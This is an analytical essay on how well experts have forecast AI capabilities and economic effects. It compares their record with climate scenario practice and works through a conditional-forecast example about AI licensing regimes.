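Forecasters did much worse at predicting some capabilities than the 2025 survey suggests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants, including specialists and superforecasters, and later scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups underestimated AI progress.

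Three of the questions were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the specialists had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that models achieved, and the superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%.

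The institute's LEAP panel of experts made a similar mistake about programming. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

That jump was less dramatic than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems, so each extra solution raises the score by almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had each solved at least one problem, and together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had.

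The largest miss was in mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven of these problems in 2000. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI in November 2026, three years after the survey.

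By 2025 experts had become less pessimistic about AI capabilities, but they still greatly underestimated them. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

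Many of those with high forecasts explained them by citing the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Some with low forecasts cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about the problems. Others pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, which was a reasonable base rate for mathematicians but a poor guide to what AI would do.

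Many forecasters with low estimates also mentioned the institute's rule that at least two years must pass between a published solution and a prize. They were forecasting when an institution would recognise a proof, as well as when AI would find one. The wait partly explains the low figures for 2027 and 2030, but it can't explain why the median for 2040 was only 60%.

The forecasts about MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, hard programming problems and mathematics all underestimated progress. One early success doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. If the researchers in 2023 had spread their probability evenly, for example, a 50% chance within 27 years would have meant about a 6% chance in the first three. But the five errors together are strong evidence of one large mistake. They don't count as five separate mistakes, because fast general progress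 would cause all of them.

In a forecast that has not yet resolved, the same panel predicted slower progress than the recent trend suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. In May, the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate took just over three hours. If that length doubles every 3.5 months, as METR's other measure recently has, it would reach eight hours around October 2026.

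### LEAP's forecasts of consequences

The panel also forecast investment, use at work and electricity in 2025. These forecasts are for 2030, so the latest figures can give only an early indication:

| Subject | Baseline | Median forecast for 2030 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global private investment in AI | $130 billion (2024) | $260 billion | $345 billion (2025) |
| US working hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 18% | 5.7% (2025) |
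| US electricity used for AI | About 1% | 7% | No comparable figure |

The investment forecast failed as quickly as the one about programming. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's summary of Stanford's AI Index, gives private investment in 2025 as $344.7 billion. If that is the same series the panel used, investment passed the median forecast for 2030 in the year the experts answered. It was also not far from $400 billion, which the median expert gave only a 25% chance of reaching by 2030. The experts had figures only up to 2024, so they misjudged current investment as well as future investment.

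The forecast for work looks reasonable so far. Generative AI's share of working hours rose by 1.6 percentage points in nine months. If it keeps rising by the same number of points every nine months, it will reach about 17% at the end of 2030, very close to the forecast, but if it keeps growing by the same *percentage*, it will reach nearly 60%. The experts were also shown a baseline of 2%, which a later version of the same study revised to 4.1%. Any experts who made their forecast by multiplying the baseline would have given a higher one with the newer figure.

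The electricity forecast will be hard to score. Murphy and colleagues note that 7% is one and a half times the share that all American data centres used at the time, so that share was a little under 5%. Data centres also run email, video and ordinary websites, so their total consumption doesn't show how much electricity went to AI.

### What predicts accuracy?

How far ahead the forecasts were made can't explain the records above. Longer-range forecasts are usually less accurate. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, cites earlier analyses in which forecasts for more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than others. Yet Kahn and Wiener got about 80% of their computing forecasts right over 33 years, while LEAP's programming forecast failed within weeks and Cotra's 24-hour forecast within two months.

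Forecast accuracy seems to depend more on whether a trend is steady than on whether it concerns capabilities or consequences. Computing grew cheaper and more powerful at a fairly constant rate from 1967 to 2000, and most of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey improved in 2025 about as fast as people who followed them expected. Forecasters failed when a trend sped up, even if they had good data on the past. This happened with forecasts of consequences (revenue and investment) in 2025 and of capabilities (software tasks and mathematics) in 2026.

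Poor data also causes errors, especially in forecasts of consequences. AI companies publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, but the survey's revenue figure was four months old, LEAP's investment figure covered the previous year, and LEAP's first estimate of AI use at work was about half the later one. Epoch AI also thinks poor data partly explains why forecasts of real-world effects were weaker, and it recommends collecting more data. If that is right, better statistics would reduce the advantage of capability forecasts.

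Unclear wording causes problems in forecasts of both capabilities and consequences. Albright's judges agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The experts who considered the two-year prize rule had similar trouble with an unclear question about mathematics.

Once we allow for these differences, little evidence remains that capabilities are inherently easier to forecast than consequences. The main exception is Wise's result, which concerns predictions made before 1940. For AI, the 2025 survey also supports the view that capabilities are easier to forecast, but the forecasts about mathematics and the 2022 tournament count heavily against it.

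More records like the annual State of AI Report would help. It labels its predictions as research, industry, policy or hardware, and marks each one a hit, a partial hit or a miss. For 2025, it correctly predicted that an open model would overtake OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, but wrongly predicted that investment in humanoid robots would tail off. Someone could compare accuracy across these categories over many years, though they would also have to judge how difficult each prediction was.

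Forecasting organisations could also test this directly by asking a random half of a panel to forecast investment, regulation and adoption before forecasting a set of capabilities, and asking the other half only about the capabilities. If the first half scored worse on capabilities, as the people who worried about companies hiding their Cybench results did, that would support forecasting capabilities separately. One-year questions would give an answer quickly, but researchers would have to wait at least ten years for results on long-range forecasts, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out.

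## When should the two forecasts be joined, and how?

The scored records don't show whether people forecast capabilities better after thinking about the consequences. Anyone who commissions the two forecasts therefore has to decide on other grounds whether to join them, mainly by asking what decision they are for.

### The case for keeping them apart

People who understand AI models usually know little about how economies absorb new technology. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues call computer scientists "ill-equipped to predict economic diffusion". Even the first step, from how well a model codes to how productive programmers become, is hard to predict. The report rates trends in computing power as a robust signal of where AI is going, but forecasts of economic impact as a weak one. A forecast that combines the two may be as uncertain as the weaker part.

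Forecasting capability separately also makes the question clearer and requires fewer numbers. Testers can check whether an agent completes a given project for $50, and a forecaster can start from today's value and a growth rate. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) names six main uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. If each can affect each of the others, a joint forecast requires estimates of 6 × 5 = 30 possible effects, most of which have little data.

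The argument is most convincing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing a pathogen, which can do damage before many people have them. Officials have to test models for these capabilities before release, so they need access to unreleased models. Sarma and colleagues advise them to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because testing too early is a much smaller mistake than being unprepared. A forecast of adoption wouldn't change when testing should start, but it could help officials judge how much harm to expect, since a new capability is of limited use to attackers who face other obstacles.

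### The case for joining them

A minister who is considering a licensing law can't learn much from a forecast that assumes there will be no such law.

Separate forecasts can also contradict each other without anyone noticing. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), reports that the cost of the computing used to train frontier models rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply the cost by about 170. A forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that somebody will pay, and Hobbs and colleagues note that investment depends on economic returns. If a finance ministry combines this forecast with an economist's forecast of slow adoption and little revenue, its plans assume that companies will keep increasing their spending despite poor returns, which investors might tolerate for a year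 or two but probably not for five.

The OECD paper shows another drawback of leaving the response out. It describes four paths for AI capabilities to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Progress could stall because current methods reach their limits, but also because investment collapses, the public turns against AI, or policy stops development. An education ministry that plans for a stall therefore doesn't know whether to expect wide use of today's AI in schools or parents who want it banned.

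Hobbs and colleagues compare the stall to the levelling off of passenger aircraft speeds around 1960, which they attribute to the sound barrier and rising drag. Concorde overcame both but was too expensive and noisy to be widely adopted, so even this example of a technical limit depends on how society responded.

The two forecasts are most worth joining when the reader's choice could change the capability, when the forecast covers a long enough period for feedback to build up, or when the same reader will rely on both. A laboratory deciding when to test for dangerous skills usually needs only the capability forecast. A British ministry can take capability as given more often than an American one, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

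Labour policy is a harder case. Sarma and colleagues think that governments can mostly respond to job losses as they appear, but that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to prepare. A ministry therefore has to estimate both what AI will be able to do and how fast firms will use it before any losses show up in the statistics.

### How climate researchers divide the work

Climate researchers face a similar problem. Warming depends on emissions, which depend on population, technology and policy, and warming then affects society. Since nobody knows how emissions will develop, modellers use a handful of scenarios that span a wide range of plausible outcomes, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*.

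The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, used four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) in its 2014 assessment. The number in each name is roughly the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A physicist could calculate the warming that RCP8.5, the highest pathway, would cause without knowing whether the emissions came from population growth or cheap coal.

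Other researchers developed five *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (SSPs), which the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) describes as different ways that global societies may develop. In SSP1, countries turn to sustainable growth, while in SSP5 they grow quickly by burning fossil fuels. Economic modellers then worked out what climate policy would bring each society to each level of heating, using stated assumptions about which countries act and when. SSP5-8.5 combines the fifth society with the highest heating and no new climate policy. The modellers found no policy that would achieve some combinations, such as keeping heating down to 2.6 watts in SSP3, a world of rival nations.

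Separate AI forecasts rarely get this kind of check. The climate teams could work separately because they had agreed to connect their results through one quantity, heating. AI forecasters could use the length of task that AI completes at a stated cost. One team would forecast how that length grows, another would forecast adoption and regulation at each length, and a third would look for combinations of these forecasts that can't occur.

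The climate method still leaves out one feedback, the effect of damage from warming on population and income. The SSPs' figures for both exclude it, so incomes in SSP5 stay very high however much the climate warms.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

According to RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, the IPCC wanted a high scenario so that its set would span the range in earlier research. Scientists and journalists widely called this scenario, RCP8.5, "business as usual". The phrase can mean "what would happen without climate policy", which is a conditional claim, or "what will happen if we carry on like this", which is a prediction. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* says RCP8.5 was originally meant to show the first, but many readers took the phrase to mean the second.

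In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in the journal *Nature* that the label was misleading. RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which they considered very unlikely. Scientific American reported that they also worried such a scenario could make the Paris Agreement's goals look less achievable than they are.

Other climate scientists disagreed. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected to the commentary and to an earlier article in which Hausfather had estimated likely warming at 3°C rather than the usual 3 to 5°C. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was willing to drop the label but thought the change "not very substantive". Later that year, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy pointed out in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway. This match is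 a good reason to use RCP8.5 for studies of the near future, but it is weak evidence about 2100 because the pathways had hardly separated by 2020.

Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) published the next set of scenarios in April without the 8.5 pathway. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) quotes their reasons for considering it implausible: the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". RealClimate replied that scientists had planned the replacement for years, as they do for each round of assessments.

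Scientists used RCP8.5 to estimate how much warming very high emissions would cause. Lower emissions don't test that estimate, so Trump's conclusion doesn't follow. But anyone who presented RCP8.5 as the expected future was also predicting emissions, and that prediction now looks wrong.

It's also hard to know what emissions would have been without climate policy. Governments adopted policies, some of which helped make renewables cheap, so nobody can observe the world the no-policy scenario described. An AI forecast that assumes no regulation will have the same problem once governments regulate.

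The new CMIP7 scenarios make their conditions harder to miss. *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7* (MatthewDahlhausen, 2026) says that none is a baseline and that each assumes less climate policy than now, current policy, or more. The medium scenario, which assumes current policy, leads to about 2.9°C of warming. The highest scenario is lower than before, but WCRP's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. AI forecasters could label their forecasts in the same way, because a reader is less likely to overlook "2047 with no major disruption" than a condition in a survey's instructions.

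### Five ways to join the forecasts

The easiest way is to **state the condition precisely**, for example "no US federal rule requires permission to train an AI model before 2031". This may take an afternoon. Precision matters because, as Sarma and colleagues report, participants' recommendations in 2024 policy exercises varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had. When this method fails, it is usually because people quote the date and drop the condition. A forecaster can also rule out too much. If a condition excludes ten independent events that each have a 10% chance of happening, it has only a 35% chance of holding, and nobody can score the forecast if it doesn't hold.

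A forecaster can then ask how likely the condition is to hold, ideally putting the question to people who know about politics. Suppose a capability has a 60% chance if there is no licensing law, and there is a 70% chance of no law. The overall chance of the capability is then between 42%, if a law would rule it out, and 72%, if a law would make it certain. Readers often multiply 60% by 70% and take 42% as the overall chance, as if the capability could never arrive under a licensing law. The two meanings of "assume no disruption" can cause another error.

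The third method is to **ask the same question under two or three named policies**, using the conditional questions that Sarma and colleagues recommend. With three policies, ten questions become thirty, which may tire a panel. At most one of the three policies will be adopted, so at least two-thirds of the answers will never be scored. The usual mistake is to treat the difference between two answers as the effect of the policy.

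Governments often prefer to **build scenarios that vary capability and response together**. This takes many people and a lot of time. More than 70 experts contributed to the Government Office for Science's first set in 2023. It had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which made 32 combinations. The team eliminated the implausible ones, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13. The office didn't publish the set until April 2025, and replaced it in June 2026.

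Two scenarios in the new set, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", show what varying the response adds. Capability gets the lowest score, 1 out of 5, in both. In Slow Burn, adoption also scores 1, because of legal, social and safety constraints, and few people lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, adoption scores about 3, many more people lose their jobs, and misuse is hard to contain even with security measures. The response also affects capability. In Open Frontier, progress slows after a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips.

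The Government Office for Science says its scenarios assume no intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test policies against them. It gives no probabilities and says it generally assumes that more capable AI will lead to more adoption. The scenarios are therefore least useful for imagining very capable AI that few organisations use, which the office considers possible.

People often mistakenly treat one scenario as a prediction, as many did with RCP8.5. Sempere warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that scenario planning may rely even more than forecasting on the assumption that we know what shape future events will take, and that planners may get no warning when none of the scenarios fits.

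Scenarios also go out of date. In the OECD's stall scenario, AI in mid-2030 can complete software tasks that take a person four hours, with a 50% success rate. Four hours was double the level when Hobbs and colleagues did their analysis. But the Government Office for Science cites a METR estimate of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper.

The most demanding option is to **build a joint model**, such as GATE. The modellers need a number for every link, and Sarma and colleagues say nobody has a model with validated parameters that leads from technical capability to social transformation. The typical failure is a precise answer that rests on guesses. If a result is the product of six numbers and each is 20% too high, the result will be about three times the true value. A joint model is more useful for finding which guess matters most than for producing a date.

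### One capability under three regimes

Suppose a panel forecasts whether AI will complete at least 80% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2030, for no more than $150 each at 2026 prices. The best published result in July 2026 was about 16%. Unreleased models count if the index's evaluators can test them, so a ban on sales wouldn't determine the answer.

The panel considers three regimes, according to the US federal rules in force on 1 January 2029:

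1. Developers don't need permission to train or release a model.
2. They need permission to release their most capable models, but not to train them.
3. They need permission to train their most capable models, whatever the rules on release.

Exactly one of these regimes must be in force on that date. The panel estimates the chance of each regime, then the chance of reaching the milestone under it. All the probabilities here are invented.

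| Regime | Chance of the regime | Chance of the milestone under it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | 50% | 41% | 20.5% |
| Permission to release | 30% | 62% | 18.6% |
| Permission to train | 20% | 45% | 9.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 48.1% |

The unconditional chance is therefore about 48%. The panel should also estimate this chance directly, as a check. If a panellist who gave the figures in the table says 65%, the answers are inconsistent, because no weighted average of 41%, 62% and 45% can exceed 62%.

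Readers can still use the table when new information arrives. For example, if it becomes certain in late 2028 that release will require permission, and nothing else has changed, they can update their forecast from 48% to 62% without a new survey.

But a minister can't use the table to predict what either rule would do. The chance of the milestone is 21 percentage points higher with a rule requiring permission to release a model, and 4 points higher with one requiring permission to train a model. Strict rules are probably a sign of fast progress, just as disruption can be, and it isn't plausible that they cause either increase.

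Suppose the panel thinks fast and slow technical progress are equally likely, and has these 1,000 possible futures in mind:

| Regime | Futures with fast progress | Share that reach the milestone | Futures with slow progress | Share that reach the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | 150 | 90% | 350 | 20% |
| Permission to release | 210 | 80% | 90 | 20% |
| Permission to train | 140 | 60% | 60 | 10% |

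The panel's forecasts follow from these figures. With no permission required, for example, 135 fast futures and 70 slow ones reach the milestone, a total of 205 out of 500, or 41%. But neither rule raises the chance of reaching the milestone, whether progress is fast or slow. The forecast for training permission is higher only because 70% of the futures with that rule have fast progress, compared with 30% of those without any rule.

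To estimate a rule's effect, we have to apply each regime to the same mixture of futures, half fast and half slow:

| Regime | Forecast if we learn it is in force | Chance if somebody imposes it regardless of progress |
|---|---|---|
| No permission | 41% | 55% |
| Permission to release | 62% | 50% |
| Permission to train | 45% | 35% |

Requiring permission to train therefore lowers the chance of the milestone by 20 percentage points, from 55% to 35%. Requiring permission to release lowers it by 5 points, perhaps because developers earn less and can afford fewer experiments.

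An investor who wants to know what to expect after a law passes should use the first column of forecasts, while a minister deciding whether to pass it needs the second. The panel could produce the second column by imagining that something unrelated to AI, such as a court ruling on a point of procedure, decides whether the law passes.

Even then, panellists have to consider anything else that could affect both the law and the milestone. A war over Taiwan, for example, might lead to strict rules and also cut off the supply of chips. A panel that forgot about the war would blame the rules for delays that the shortage caused.
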